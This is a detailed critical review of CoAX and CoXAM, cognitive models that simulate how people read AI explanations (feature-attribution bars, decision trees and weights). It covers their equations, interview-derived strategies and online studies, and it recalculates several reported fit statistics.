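Students shown feature importance, which keeps only the positive scores, used three strategies. In salient-features categorization, they looked at the attributes with the longest bars for the current wine and recalled earlier wines with similar values. In attribution sum, they decided from experience which label each value pointed to, then added up the bars for each label. In importance categorization, they looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's values. One student's rule was that a wine is Type 1 if vinegar taint has a longer bar than alcohol. Such rules are unreliable because an attribute's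 importance depends on its value.

With signed bars, every student ended up using the attribution sum strategy, though often only roughly. One relied on a single very long bar, and another counted the bars of each colour.

Some students stopped using the explanation. One relied on the importance bars at first, found that the resulting predictions were sometimes wrong, and went back to judging by a few attributes.

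In the importance format, every bar supports the label the AI chose, because the scores measure support for the AI's own prediction and the negative ones are removed. A reader who knew this would need to work out the direction of only one bar. The students who summed the bars seem to have missed this. One student weighed a bar for high sulphates, which they thought favoured Type 2, against other bars they thought favoured Type 1. The tutorial in the later online study described the bars only as showing how important each value was.

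### From strategies to formulas

In CoAX, a remembered case has more influence if it is recent and resembles the current one. Its weight is

S = e^(−α·d) / √t

where d is its distance from the current case, t is its age, and α is how sharply the weight falls with distance. The probability of a label is that label's share of the total weight.

Suppose α is 2 and someone remembers two wines. The memory of a Type 1 wine at distance 0.2 and age 4 has a weight of e^(−0.4)/2 = 0.335. The memory of a Type 2 wine at distance 0.1 and age 25 has a weight of e^(−0.2)/5 = 0.164. Type 1 gets 0.335/0.499, or about 67%, of the total weight. The Type 2 wine is more similar, but the memory of it is much older.

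The values of α fitted to people were much higher, averaging between 24 and 31 depending on the strategy. With α = 24, the same two memories give Type 1 only 18%, so resemblance matters much more than recency. The values are high partly because CoAX measures distance as the average squared difference across salient features. Two wines that differ by 0.2 on each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1, are therefore only 0.04 apart.

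The model also simulates forgetting by excluding any case whose activation, here −½ ln t, is below a threshold fitted to the person. At the strictest threshold the researchers allowed, −1.5, this excludes cases with an age above about 20. The Type 2 wine in the example would then have no influence, and Type 1 would get 100%.

The strategies differ in what they compare. For sensitive features, CoAX ranks the attributes by how well they separated the labels during practice:

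t_r = |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the attribute's averages for the two labels, s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of remembered cases. Suppose someone remembers five wines of each type. If alcohol averages 10% in one type and 11.5% in the other, with standard deviations of 0.5, alcohol scores 4.7. If pH averages 3.30 and 3.35, with standard deviations of 0.15, pH scores 0.5. A simulated person who attends to only one of these attributes would use alcohol.

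For salient features, CoAX instead picks the attributes with the longest bars on the current screen, so the selection can vary by wine. Importance categorization uses the same ranking and recall as sensitive features but treats the bar lengths as if they were the wine's measurements.

Attribution sum adds up the bars and converts the total into a probability:

P(Type 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ζ·Σ aᵣyᵣ))

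Here aᵣ is the length of a bar, yᵣ is +1 if the person thinks the bar favours Type 2 and −1 if Type 1, and ζ is how strongly the total affects the answer. Signed bars show yᵣ directly, but importance bars don't, so the model infers yᵣ for each attribute from remembered cases with similar values.

In the invented example from the first section, the signed scores sum to +0.22. With the average fitted ζ of 2.83, the simulated person clicks Type 2 with a probability of 65%. The importance version shows only 0.30 for alcohol, 0.15 for sulphates and 0.02 for sulphur dioxide. If the person correctly recalls that all three favour Type 2, the probability is 79%. If they misremember which type alcohol favours, the total becomes −0.13 and the probability falls to 41%, so they are more likely to click the other type.

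Each of the four strategies has three fitted parameters: the forgetting threshold, the number of attributes considered, and either α or ζ. CoAX also includes a random strategy with no fitted parameters, which gives each label a 50% probability.

### The study of 335 people

The online study tested whether these strategies could account for a larger group's choices. Besides the wine dataset, it used one for predicting whether a person has a high income and another for predicting which type of trees covers a patch of forest. The AI systems for income and forest were boosted decision trees. LIME generated the explanations for wine and income, and SHAP generated those for forest.

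Each volunteer completed two sessions, each with ten practice cases and 36 test cases. Half of the test cases showed bars, except in the group without explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues assigned people to importance bars, signed bars and no bars in a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, because importance bars had produced the most strategies. As a result, only about 48 people saw no explanations, or about 16 per dataset.

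The table gives the percentage of test cases on which people and simulated people matched the AI's label.

| Bars in practice | Bars in test | Income: people | Income: CoAX | Forest: people | Forest: CoAX | Wine: people | Wine: CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Yes | 85.8 | 78.9 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Importance | Yes | 80.1 | 77.4 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Signed | No | 79.7 | 73.4 | 56.6 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
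| Importance | No | 73.7 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| None | No | 68.4 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Signed bars helped most while they were on the screen. In the forest task, people with importance bars did 33 points worse than people with signed bars and hardly better than people with no explanation, so removing the negative scores eliminated almost all of the benefit.

It is less clear whether explanations taught people anything they could use later. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that people who had practised with bars generally did significantly better without them than people who had never seen any. The tests in their appendix support this in only one of six comparisons, importance bars for wine. The no-explanation group was so small that the study could have missed real effects in the other five.

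The simulated averages follow the human ones closely, with a reported correlation of 0.988. The averages in the table give about 0.95, perhaps because they come from a different batch of simulated people. The simulated and human averages typically differ by 3 percentage points. For income, CoAX's averages are too low in every condition, by 5.6 points on average, a consistent underestimate that a correlation does not show.

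The match is also less impressive than it looks because the researchers fitted CoAX's parameters to the answers of the same volunteers they compared it with. They also gave the simulated people the same mix of strategies as the volunteers. The main constraint was that each strategy's parameters came from one distribution for all three datasets. The comparison shows that the fitted strategies can reproduce the main differences between conditions, but not that CoAX could have forecast them for a designer.

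### Which strategies people appeared to use

Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred strategies by fitting the candidates to each block of 18 test choices and keeping the one with the lowest BIC. Random guessing best described 14.2% of participants, and the share was almost the same in each session. The remaining percentages exclude these participants.

When signed bars were visible, everyone else was matched to the attribution sum strategy. After the researchers removed the bars, between 32% and 65% of these people, depending on the dataset, still appeared to add up remembered influences, and the rest appeared to rely on a few sensitive attributes. The people who never saw bars were all matched to the sensitive features strategy, as expected, because the other three strategies require bars.

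Importance bars split people up, as they had in the interviews:

| Inferred strategy with importance bars visible | Share of people across datasets |
|---|---|
| Attribution sum | 37–39% |
| Sensitive features (ignores the bars) | 22–35% |
| Salient features | 18–37% |
| Importance categorization | 3–7% |

So perhaps a quarter to a third of the people who were not guessing ignored the explanation they were shown. This estimate is more useful to a designer than an average accuracy of 62% or 65%, because it suggests what to change. A better attribution method won't help people who ignore the bars, but showing the signs should help those who add up the bars and misremember which way each one points. The results for signed bars are consistent with that.

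People matched to attribution sum were the most accurate users of importance bars, but this does not show that the strategy made them accurate. The researchers inferred the strategy from the same answers they used to measure accuracy. Someone who matches the AI on 17 of 18 wines will usually be assigned to whichever strategy matches the AI most often, regardless of how they reached their answers. A stronger test would be to teach one group to add up the bars, or tell them that every importance bar supports the AI's label, and see whether their accuracy rises.

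### How well CoAX fits individual choices

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three ordinary learners on the volunteers' individual choices. The table gives the average NLL per choice and the average BIC per block of 18 choices. Lower is better for both.

| Explanation | Measure | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | NLL | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
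| | BIC | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| Importance | NLL | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| | BIC | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| Attribution | NLL | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| | BIC | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 | 25.7 |

CoAX has the lowest NLL in every condition. With signed bars, its NLL of 0.31 means it typically gave a 73% probability to the answer a person actually chose, compared with 65% for the neural network.

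On BIC, however, CoAX scores worse with signed bars (25.7) than both the neural network (21.3) and the nearest-neighbour method (22.3), although the published table marks CoAX in bold as the best fit. Random guessing on 18 choices scores 24.95, better than CoAX's average in all three conditions.

BIC heavily penalizes models with several parameters when there are so few choices. The penalty for three parameters is 8.67, about a third of the coin's entire score. The researchers also fitted each block separately, so the penalties for a volunteer's four blocks add up to 34.7. Fitting one set of three parameters to all 72 choices would reduce the total penalty to 12.8. This joint fit would be a fairer test if people's memory and attention stay fairly constant.

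The published averages show a more basic problem with CoAX's BIC figures. Random guessing, which has a BIC of 24.95, was one of the candidate strategies, and the researchers kept the candidate with the lowest BIC, so no block or average should exceed 24.95. CoAX's BIC also doesn't match its NLL. With signed bars, an NLL of 0.31 and three parameters give a BIC of 2 × 18 × 0.31 + 8.67 = 19.8, not the reported 25.7. The same calculation gives 25.6 without explanations and 22.4 with importance bars. The learners' NLL and BIC figures are consistent if each learner has two parameters.

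If the NLLs and the parameter count are right, CoAX has the best BIC in every condition except the one without explanations, where only the coin's is better. If the published BICs are right, the coin has a better BIC than CoAX in every condition, and so do two of the learners in the condition with signed bars. Someone with the individual fits would have to recalculate the BICs to find out which is right. The appendix contains another inconsistency. The fitted values of α for sensitive features have a mean of 24.2 and a standard deviation of 31.7, but the researchers searched only between 1 and 40, and values in that range with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 19.

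Neither measure shows how well CoAX predicts choices it was not fitted to. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report no held-out results, so CoAX's scores come from the same 18 answers used to choose its strategy and fit its parameters. BIC penalizes CoAX for its parameters but not for choosing the best of several strategies. Each volunteer completed two sessions, so the researchers could run a better test on their existing data by fitting CoAX to the first session and predicting the answers in the second.

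The learners are also a fairly weak baseline. Each one trained on the ten practice cases from a single session, labelled with the AI's answers. The researchers then tuned two settings, such as tree depth and the amount of smoothing, to better match that volunteer's choices. The learners are therefore similar to SimEvals with some adjustment for each person. They have to discover from ten examples that adding up signed bars gives the AI's label, and with signed bars they matched the AI less often than people did. The researchers gave CoAX that rule because the interviews had revealed it.

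The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that twenty interviews can provide knowledge that a learner can't extract from ten cases. It did not compare CoAX with imitation learning on pooled human choices, even though the volunteers made 24,120 test choices, about six times as many as Li and Yin used. A network trained on most of those volunteers might also have learned that people add up signed bars. The study also did not include a model like ToMnet, which could have used a new volunteer's first session to predict their choices in the second.

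### Whether 18 choices can reveal a strategy

CoAX's main advantage over a black-box network is that it infers the strategy behind a person's answers, which is useful only if the inference is correct. The standard check is a recovery test, in which researchers simulate people with known strategies, classify the simulated answers, and count how often the classification matches the true strategy. Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not report a recovery test.

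Recovery tests of other strategy sets suggest caution in inferring people's strategies from their choices. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) simulated people who each used one of five strategies to choose between two options. Each made 60 choices, of which 10% to 25% were errors. Choices alone identified the right strategy 76.1% of the time when the cases were those on which the strategies disagreed most, and 41.6% of the time when the cases were drawn at random. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. CoAX has only 18 choices per block, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not describe selecting test cases to separate its strategies.

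Some of CoAX's strategies probably produce very similar answers. If an AI relies mainly on alcohol and sulphates, those two attributes will separate the practice wines best and have the longest bars on most screens. Someone who always uses those two attributes will then give mostly the same answers as someone who follows the longest bars, although only the second person is reading the explanation. The estimate that 22% to 35% of people ignored the importance bars depends on telling these two groups apart.

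Using BIC to choose between strategies can bias the choice toward simpler ones. In *Due process in dual process*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills simulated people who sorted items into two categories by various rules. When one attribute was enough to sort the items correctly, BIC classified 95% of the people using a two-attribute rule as using a one-attribute rule, because both rules gave the same answers on those items and BIC favors the rule with fewer parameters. They also simulated people who all followed explicit rules and closely reproduced the results of a published experiment that had been taken as evidence for two separate learning systems.

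BIC penalises extra parameters. CoAX's four main strategies have three each, so the penalty is the same for all of them, but random guessing has none and is therefore favoured. A strategy that is equally confident about every answer must match at least 15 of a person's 18 choices to get a better BIC than random guessing. Someone who consistently added up the bars but made mistakes on four wines could be labelled a random guesser, as could someone who used a method CoAX does not include. The 14.2% labelled as random guessers may therefore include people who were trying.

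*What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes similar problems in an experiment where real people learn to predict the weather from sets of cards. More than one strategy fitted most participants well enough to count as a match. The researchers also identified a strategy that earlier work had overlooked, and they warn that an analysis will misclassify people if it leaves out the strategy those people used.

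CoAX leaves out at least one method that came up in the interviews, counting the bars on each side. If a wine has signed scores of +0.30, +0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, someone who adds them gets +0.30 and clicks Type 2, while someone who counts sees three negative bars and two positive ones and clicks Type 1. The two methods agree on many ordinary wines, but a test set with several wines like this one would distinguish them. It could also include wines for which the longest bar and the sum point to different types.

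Recording decision times as well as choices would also help. In simulations by Jekel and colleagues, adding decision times raised correct identification from 41.6% to 80.5% for randomly drawn cases, and from 76.1% to 93.4% for selected cases. Bin Rawshan and colleagues include response times in their other model, in *Rules or Weights?*. For CoAX, a recovery test would be the easiest first step, since it needs only the existing test cases and simulated people.

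### Saliency maps and what people can see

An earlier theory of how people read explanations did face a held-out test. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. They assume that people begin by expecting the AI to see what they see. People then compare the map with the region they would have marked themselves for each possible label:

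P(c | map) ∝ P(c) · e^(−λ(1 − s_c))

Here P(c) is how often people choose label c without a map, s_c is the similarity between the map and the regions that other people drew for that label, and λ is the only fitted number. Suppose 80% of people expect the AI to call an image a toaster and 20% expect a quill. If the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the toaster drawings and 0.8 to the quill drawings, then with λ = 4 the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to 65%.

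Yang and colleagues tested this on 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. For each image, they set λ using the other 88 and predicted how people would respond to it. The predictions were significantly better than those of a version that ignored the map. Across images, predicted and actual agreement with the AI had a rank correlation of 0.86, although people's expectations without a map probably account for much of that.

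This is better evidence of prediction than CoAX has, but the theory predicts the average response of a group, which is easier than predicting what an individual will do. It also needs people to draw regions for every new image, as 137 people did for these 89 images, whereas CoAX can simulate a response to a new wine without new human data.

CoAX receives each bar's length as an exact number, while a person has to see the bar and understand what it stands for. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in a framework called CUE, which links legibility to perceiving a display, readability to comprehending it, and interpretability to drawing conclusions about the AI.

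In Labarta and colleagues' experiment, 455 people looked at heatmaps in three colour schemes and judged whether an AI had classified each image correctly. They were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, and the colour scheme did not significantly affect accuracy. The 78 participants with visual impairments reported more effort and less confidence, even with a colour scheme designed for accessibility. With accuracy so close to chance, the experiment could hardly have shown that legibility affects understanding, though Labarta and colleagues take the results as support for CUE. CUE also does not calculate what a person will choose, so its predictions cannot be scored against CoAX's.

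### Experiments on simulated people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used CoAX as a designer might, to explore questions that would be expensive to study with volunteers. They created 100 simulated people per condition, using the parameters and mix of strategies from the human study, and gave them wine and forest cases. They varied the number of practice cases from 1 to 13, the number of attributes from 1 to 9, and the attribution method.

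Accuracy improved with practice when the bars were absent, then levelled off. With signed bars visible, accuracy was already at its highest after the first practice case. Adding attributes lowered accuracy without bars, lowered it less with importance bars, and raised it with signed bars. LIME and SHAP gave similar results overall, although LIME was less helpful in signed form. Input gradients, which measure how the AI's output responds to a tiny change in each input, did worst.

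The researchers present these results as hypotheses, and nobody has tested them on people. Some follow almost directly from how CoAX works. For example, the model needs no memory to add up visible signed bars, so practice makes no difference in the simulation. A real person might need several cases to realise that adding the bars works.

The prediction about extra attributes is the most doubtful. CoAX assumes that nine bars are no more tiring to add up than two, and that the mix of strategies stays the same as attributes are added. Everyone in the human study saw five attributes. With nine, some people who had been adding up the bars might look only at the longest one or ignore the explanation, and signed bars could then become less useful as attributes are added. A small study with three, five and nine signed bars would test this. If accuracy fell with more bars, CoAX would need to represent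 the effort of reading them.

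## CoXAM: simulating users who choose between reasoning strategies

*Rules or Weights?*, by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, describes CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model), which, unlike CoAX, gives simulated users a reason to take shortcuts. CoXAM assumes computational rationality, so on every trial a simulated user picks a reasoning strategy by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes to reach one.

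CoAX's bars changed with every wine, whereas CoXAM's volunteers saw one explanation of how the AI behaves in general. A weights explanation gives each attribute a fixed factor. The user multiplies each attribute's value by its factor and adds the results, and a positive total means Type 2. A rules explanation is a small decision tree. For one wine, a student followed the tree from alcohol (13, above the threshold of 11) to vinegar taint (below 0.56) to sulphates (0.77, above 0.5) and arrived at Type 2. Both kinds of explanation only approximate the AI, which is a neural network.

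### Seven strategies from 24 interviews

Bin Rawshan and colleagues again began by listening to people, asking 24 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting the AI's labels and then while moving sliders to change them.

The students used three strategies to predict labels. In approximate calculation, they multiplied and added rough figures, often skipping attributes that contributed little. In intuitive weighting, they avoided arithmetic and went by whether each value looked high or low and which way they remembered it pushing the AI's prediction. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call this feature attribution, a more confusing name because the attribution happens in the student's head and not on the screen. In tree tracing, they followed a decision tree's branches from the top, either on the screen or from memory.

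Students used four strategies to change a label. In inverse calculation, they worked out how far the total was from zero and divided by an attribute's factor. One student needed to lower a mushroom's total by 290, and the factor for height was 90, so the height had to fall by a little over 3. Others did this intuitively, changing an influential attribute until they felt that the label would change. With a tree, students used threshold crossing: they chose a node on the path and moved its attribute just past the threshold. Some students repeated an edit they had made earlier, which psychologists would call an availability heuristic.

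### Recalling an explanation

CoXAM stores an explanation as a set of small memories called chunks. Each factor in a weights explanation is one chunk. A tree needs many more, because each node has separate chunks for its attribute, its threshold and each branch, and each end point has a chunk for its label. To recall a chunk, the simulated user starts from a cue, such as a node's position in the tree, and retrieves the chunk with the highest activation. Recall fails if that activation is below a minimum fitted to the person.

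Users can also recall the wrong memory. Each mismatch between a chunk and the cue lowers the chunk's activation by 1, but a recently used chunk can still be recalled despite this penalty. Suppose a tree tests alcohol twice, with a threshold of 11 at the top and 9.8 lower down, and the user is trying to recall 9.8. They last used 9.8 nine steps ago, so its activation is −½ ln 9 = −1.10. They used 11 one step ago, so its activation is 0, minus 1 for belonging to the wrong node, which gives −1. Without noise, the user recalls 11 because its activation is higher, and may take the wrong branch. Several students described this kind of mistake.

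Intuitive weighting depends less on exact recall. The simulated user keeps a rough weight for each attribute, consisting of a best guess and an uncertainty. The guess starts at +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the real factor, and shifts whenever the AI's answer appears, so the user can keep learning without ever recalling the factor. For example, an attribute might have a value of 0.8, a starting guess of 1 and an uncertainty of 1, and the user might give Type 2 a probability of 60%. The guess then rises to 1.28 if the AI's answer is Type 2 and falls to 0.58 if it is Type 1.

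### From evidence to a choice

The partial sums rarely all point the same way, so CoXAM measures how clearly they favour one label:

E = |total of the partial sums| / (total of their sizes, ignoring signs)

Partial sums of +6, −4 and +1 add up to 3, and their sizes add up to 11, so the evidence score E is 3/11, or 0.27. If all three were positive, E would be 1.

A drift-diffusion model then converts the evidence into a choice and a time. Psychologists use this kind of model for quick decisions between two options. It assumes that evidence builds up unevenly, like a drunk walker drifting toward one side of a road, until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The chance of choosing the label that the total favours is

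P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bE/s²))

and the expected time in seconds is

T = (b/E) · tanh(bE/s²)

Here b is how much evidence the user waits for, s is the noise in their thinking, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With b = 1 and s = 1, the user in the example picks the favoured label 63% of the time and takes 1.0 seconds. Waiting for three times as much evidence (b = 3) raises the chance to 84% but takes 7.4 seconds. If the partial sums were +6, +4 and −1, E would be 9/11, and the user would have the same 84% chance with b = 1 and take 0.8 seconds. CoXAM also adds one second for every item the user reads and two seconds for every mental calculation.

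For a tree, the evidence score is the sum of the distances between the attribute values and the thresholds along the path. This is questionable because a user can take the wrong branch when one value is close to its threshold, however clear the other steps are. A path with distances of 0.01 and 0.90 scores higher than one with distances of 0.40 and 0.40, although users are probably less likely to make a mistake on the second path.

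### Putting a price on a second

The value of a strategy is

V = U − c·T

where U is the probability of a correct answer, T is the total time in seconds, and c is how much accuracy the user would give up to save a second. In the counterfactual task, U is instead the probability that the edit changes the AI's label.

A small neural network called the controller chooses the strategy, how much evidence to wait for and which attributes to consider. Its inputs include the user's retrieval threshold, noise and time cost, and how often each strategy has succeeded so far and how long it took. The controller learns by trial and error, with V as its reward.

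Bin Rawshan and colleagues report how accurate and how slow each strategy was in their simulations of forward simulation:

| Strategy | Wine, explanation visible | Wine, from memory | Mushrooms, explanation visible | Mushrooms, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree tracing | 72.1%, 8.7 s | 65.5%, 8.3 s | 74.6%, 9.2 s | 63.2%, 8.9 s |
| Approximate calculation | 48.6%, 11.4 s | 49.1%, 9.4 s | 64.6%, 11.0 s | 60.9%, 10.7 s |
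| Intuitive weighting | 75.5%, 11.2 s | 73.5%, 11.0 s | 49.4%, 11.2 s | 56.1%, 12.3 s |

These figures make it possible to calculate when a user should switch. Take someone who has learned both explanations of the wine AI and now has to answer from memory. Intuitive weighting is 8.0 percentage points more accurate than tree tracing but takes 2.7 seconds longer. The two strategies have equal value when

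c = 0.080 / 2.7 = 0.030

Someone who would give up more than about 3 percentage points of accuracy to save a second should therefore use the tree. At c = 0.02, intuitive weighting is worth 0.515 and tree tracing 0.489. At c = 0.04, tree tracing is worth more, at 0.323 compared with 0.295 for intuitive weighting.

If the tree is on the screen and the user has to remember the weights, the accuracy gap shrinks to 1.4 points and the user switches strategies at a time penalty of only 0.6 points per second. For mushrooms, tree tracing is both the fastest and the most accurate strategy, so no time penalty would make a user abandon it. These switching points are approximate because the simulated accuracies have margins of error and the controller can adjust how much evidence it waits for instead of changing strategy.

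### What 340 people did

The online study assigned 340 people to either the wine or the mushroom task, and showed them rules, weights or, in a hybrid condition, one or the other at random. The mushroom AI classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, again under neutral names. Each person first predicted the AI's labels for 40 cases, seeing its answer after each one, and then edited 40 cases without learning whether the edits had worked. The explanation was visible on only some trials. Because each explanation matched the AI on 90% of the cases, someone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90% in the forward task.

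People in the rules condition correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom labels with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory. For wine, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% when the tree was hidden. Hiding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy for people who had learned the weights.

CoXAM attributes this contrast to memory. Tracing a three-level tree from memory takes about ten successful recalls: an attribute, a threshold and a branch at each level, then a label. If each recall succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. Someone who forgets one of six weights still has the other five, and someone using intuitive weighting may not need the numbers. In the simulations, raising the retrieval threshold had the least effect on intuitive weighting.

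The same reasoning implies that larger trees should be harder to remember. With two levels instead of three, the chain has about seven recalls and would succeed 70% of the time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave some people two-level trees and others three-level trees, but found no significant effect of complexity. This direct check of the proposed mechanism does not support it, although with an average of about 28 people per combination of conditions, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

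When people worked from memory on the wine data, they did better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). The simulated strategies show the same pattern, with intuitive weighting at 73.5% and tree tracing at 65.5%. On the mushroom data, with the explanation visible, rules did better than weights (78.7% to 65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree and the mushroom data contain more relationships that a weighted sum cannot capture.

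They also suggest that simulated users preferred approximate calculation for mushrooms and intuitive weighting for wine because the wine task involves larger numbers, which make mental arithmetic harder. But nothing in CoXAM's equations makes large numbers harder. The evidence score is a ratio, so multiplying every partial sum by 100 doesn't change it, and each calculation takes two seconds however many digits it involves. Approximate calculation does badly in the model when large partial sums nearly cancel out. Partial sums of +60, −58 and +1 add up to 3, as in the earlier example, but the evidence score is only 3/119, so the user is close to guessing. That may have happened with wine, and it would call for a different remedy from simply rounding the numbers.

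### Edits that change the explanation's answer but not the AI's

People found the counterfactual task much harder. For wine, they changed the AI's label on 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

CoXAM's account of the wine result is more informative than its account of the forward task because the researchers checked each simulated edit against both the AI and the explanation. With the tree visible, threshold crossing changed the tree's answer 61.3% of the time but the AI's answer only 33.2% of the time. Inverse calculation with weights changed the explanation's answer 57.0% of the time and the AI's answer 47.3% of the time. Many of the tree users' edits would therefore have worked if the tree had accurately shown where the AI's answer changes. The tree matched the AI on 90% of the test cases, but that is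 weak evidence that its thresholds are in the right places.

A designer could respond to this result by choosing a tree that follows the AI's boundary more closely, or by advising people to move well past each threshold, since larger margins raised accuracy in the simulations. More practice or a clearer layout would help people apply the tree's thresholds, but the thresholds would still be wrong.

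Repeating an earlier edit also contributed to the low scores. CoXAM estimates that people with rules did this on about 43% of trials, and for wine it worked only 21% to 25% of the time. Combining these rates with the 29% to 33% success rate of threshold crossing gives an overall accuracy of roughly 28%, close to the 26.8% that people achieved. However, the 43% is inferred from the fitted model, since nobody observed which strategies the online volunteers used.

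### Reproducing users and predicting new ones

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted CoXAM to each volunteer's choices, simulated people with the fitted settings, and compared average human and simulated accuracy across 12 conditions in each task. The correlation was 0.91 for forward simulation, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation, with a typical error of 5.5 points. The results show that CoXAM can reproduce users it has been fitted to, but not that it can predict new ones.

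To model individual choices in the forward task, the researchers fitted three parameters per person: the retrieval threshold, the noise and the time cost. Predicting choices by coin flip gives an NLL of 27.7 over 40 trials and a BIC of 55.5. The table compares CoXAM's BIC with that of the best baseline in each condition.

| Volunteers | Best baseline | Baseline's BIC | CoXAM's BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
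| Wine, rules | Decision tree | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| Wine, weights | Linear regression | 59.7 | 50.9 |
| Wine, hybrid | Decision tree | 56.1 | 51.5 |
| Mushrooms, rules | Decision tree | 47.1 | 52.5 |
| Mushrooms, weights | Nearest neighbours | 63.6 | 54.1 |
| Mushrooms, hybrid | Nearest neighbours | 61.8 | 52.7 |

CoXAM predicts people's answers better than a coin flip in every condition, while CoAX, judging by its published BICs, did so only in some. The margins are modest, with CoXAM typically giving a probability of 58% to 62% to the answer a person chose. For mushrooms with rules, the plain decision tree had a better BIC because it needed only one fitted number.

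The baselines are surprisingly poor. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report 14 NLLs for them, and eight are worse than the coin's 27.7. The nearest-neighbour method doesn't use the explanation, so its poor results are understandable. The decision tree and linear regression baselines blend the explanation's own prediction with an even guess, to allow for human mistakes. With enough blending they would match the coin, so a version fitted properly to each person should never do worse than 27.7. Yet the linear baseline reached 37.0 for mushrooms with weights.

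A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. If people followed the tree equally often whether or not it matched the AI, their average accuracy implies that they gave the tree's answer on about 77% of mushroom trials and 74% of wine trials. With the best blend, the tree baseline's NLL for mushrooms would be 21.8, almost the same as the published 21.7. For wine, its NLL would be 22.8, much better than the published 26.8, and its BIC would be 49.4, close to CoXAM's 48.8.

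The tree baseline also makes the same prediction whether or not the tree is on the screen. If it could use one blend for visible trees and another for remembered ones, its NLL for mushrooms would be about 20.8 on the same assumption. CoXAM's NLL is 20.7, with one more fitted number. Much of what CoXAM captures in the rules condition may therefore be that people usually follow the tree, but less reliably from memory.

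For the counterfactual task, the researchers scored only which of the six attributes a person chose to edit. Their main baseline uses SHAP to measure each attribute's overall importance to the AI, and assumes that people choose attributes in proportion to that importance. The baseline has no fitted parameters, while CoXAM has three. One of these is a margin, which replaces the noise and determines how far past a boundary the user moves the slider. The published BICs for CoXAM are exactly twice the NLLs, so they include no penalty for these parameters. The last two columns of the table are calculated with the penalty included.

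| Volunteers | SHAP baseline | CoXAM, as published | CoXAM, two parameters | CoXAM, three parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, rules | 84.2 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
| Wine, weights | 112.6 | 103.6 | 111.0 | 114.7 |
| Wine, hybrid | 109.4 | 90.0 | 97.4 | 101.1 |
| Mushrooms, rules | 100.4 | 91.6 | 99.0 | 102.7 |
| Mushrooms, weights | 110.2 | 101.2 | 108.6 | 112.3 |
| Mushrooms, hybrid | 102.0 | 93.2 | 100.6 | 104.3 |

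(The published SHAP figure for wine with the hybrid is 106.4, but twice its NLL of 54.7 is 109.4. CoXAM is ahead either way.)

With a penalty for all three parameters, the SHAP baseline is ahead in four of the six conditions. With a penalty for two, CoXAM is ahead in all six, though by less than 2 points in four of them. Penalizing two is arguably fairer, because the third parameter, the margin, mainly affects how far people move the slider, which this score doesn't measure. Still, a baseline that doesn't use the explanation on the screen comes close to a detailed model of how people use it. A baseline that assumes people tend to edit the same attribute again would be another useful comparison, since repetition is one of CoXAM's strategies.

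The existing data would support a much stronger test. CoXAM treats the retrieval threshold and the time cost as characteristics of a person, but the researchers fitted them separately for the two tasks. They could instead use each person's values from the forward session to predict that person's edits. They could also fit the model to people who saw only rules or only weights and predict the choices of the hybrid group. A designer with records of two separate explanations would face much the same problem when considering whether to combine them.

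### What the time cost adds

CoXAM penalises time spent reasoning, which lets it predict when people will give up some accuracy to save time. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues increased this penalty in simulations, users considered fewer attributes and became less accurate. In the hybrid condition for wine, simulated users preferred tree tracing because it was quicker, even though intuitive weighting was slightly more accurate.

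It is not clear whether this improves the fit to real people, because the researchers do not compare CoXAM with a version that has no time cost or one that picks strategies at random. Over 40 trials, each fitted parameter adds 3.7 to the BIC, so the time cost is worth including only if it lowers a person's total NLL by more than about 1.8. Fitting a version without the time cost to check this would take little extra work.

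Choices alone may also not be enough to estimate the time cost, because a higher time cost, more noise and a higher retrieval threshold all lower accuracy in the simulations. In the drift-diffusion equations, a user with b = 1 and s = 1 has exactly the same accuracy as one with b = 4 and s = 2. For the partial sums +6, −4 and +1, both are right 63% of the time, but the first takes 1.0 seconds and the second takes 3.9. Recorded response times could distinguish these users. CoXAM calculates response times, but Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted it to choices alone and did not try to match its times closely to people's.

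Response times could also resolve a contradiction in the paper. The researchers say noisier thinking is slower, but their equation makes it faster because random fluctuations carry the user to a boundary sooner. With b = 3, doubling the noise from 1 to 2 cuts the time from 7.4 seconds to 2.2 and lowers accuracy from 84% to 60%.

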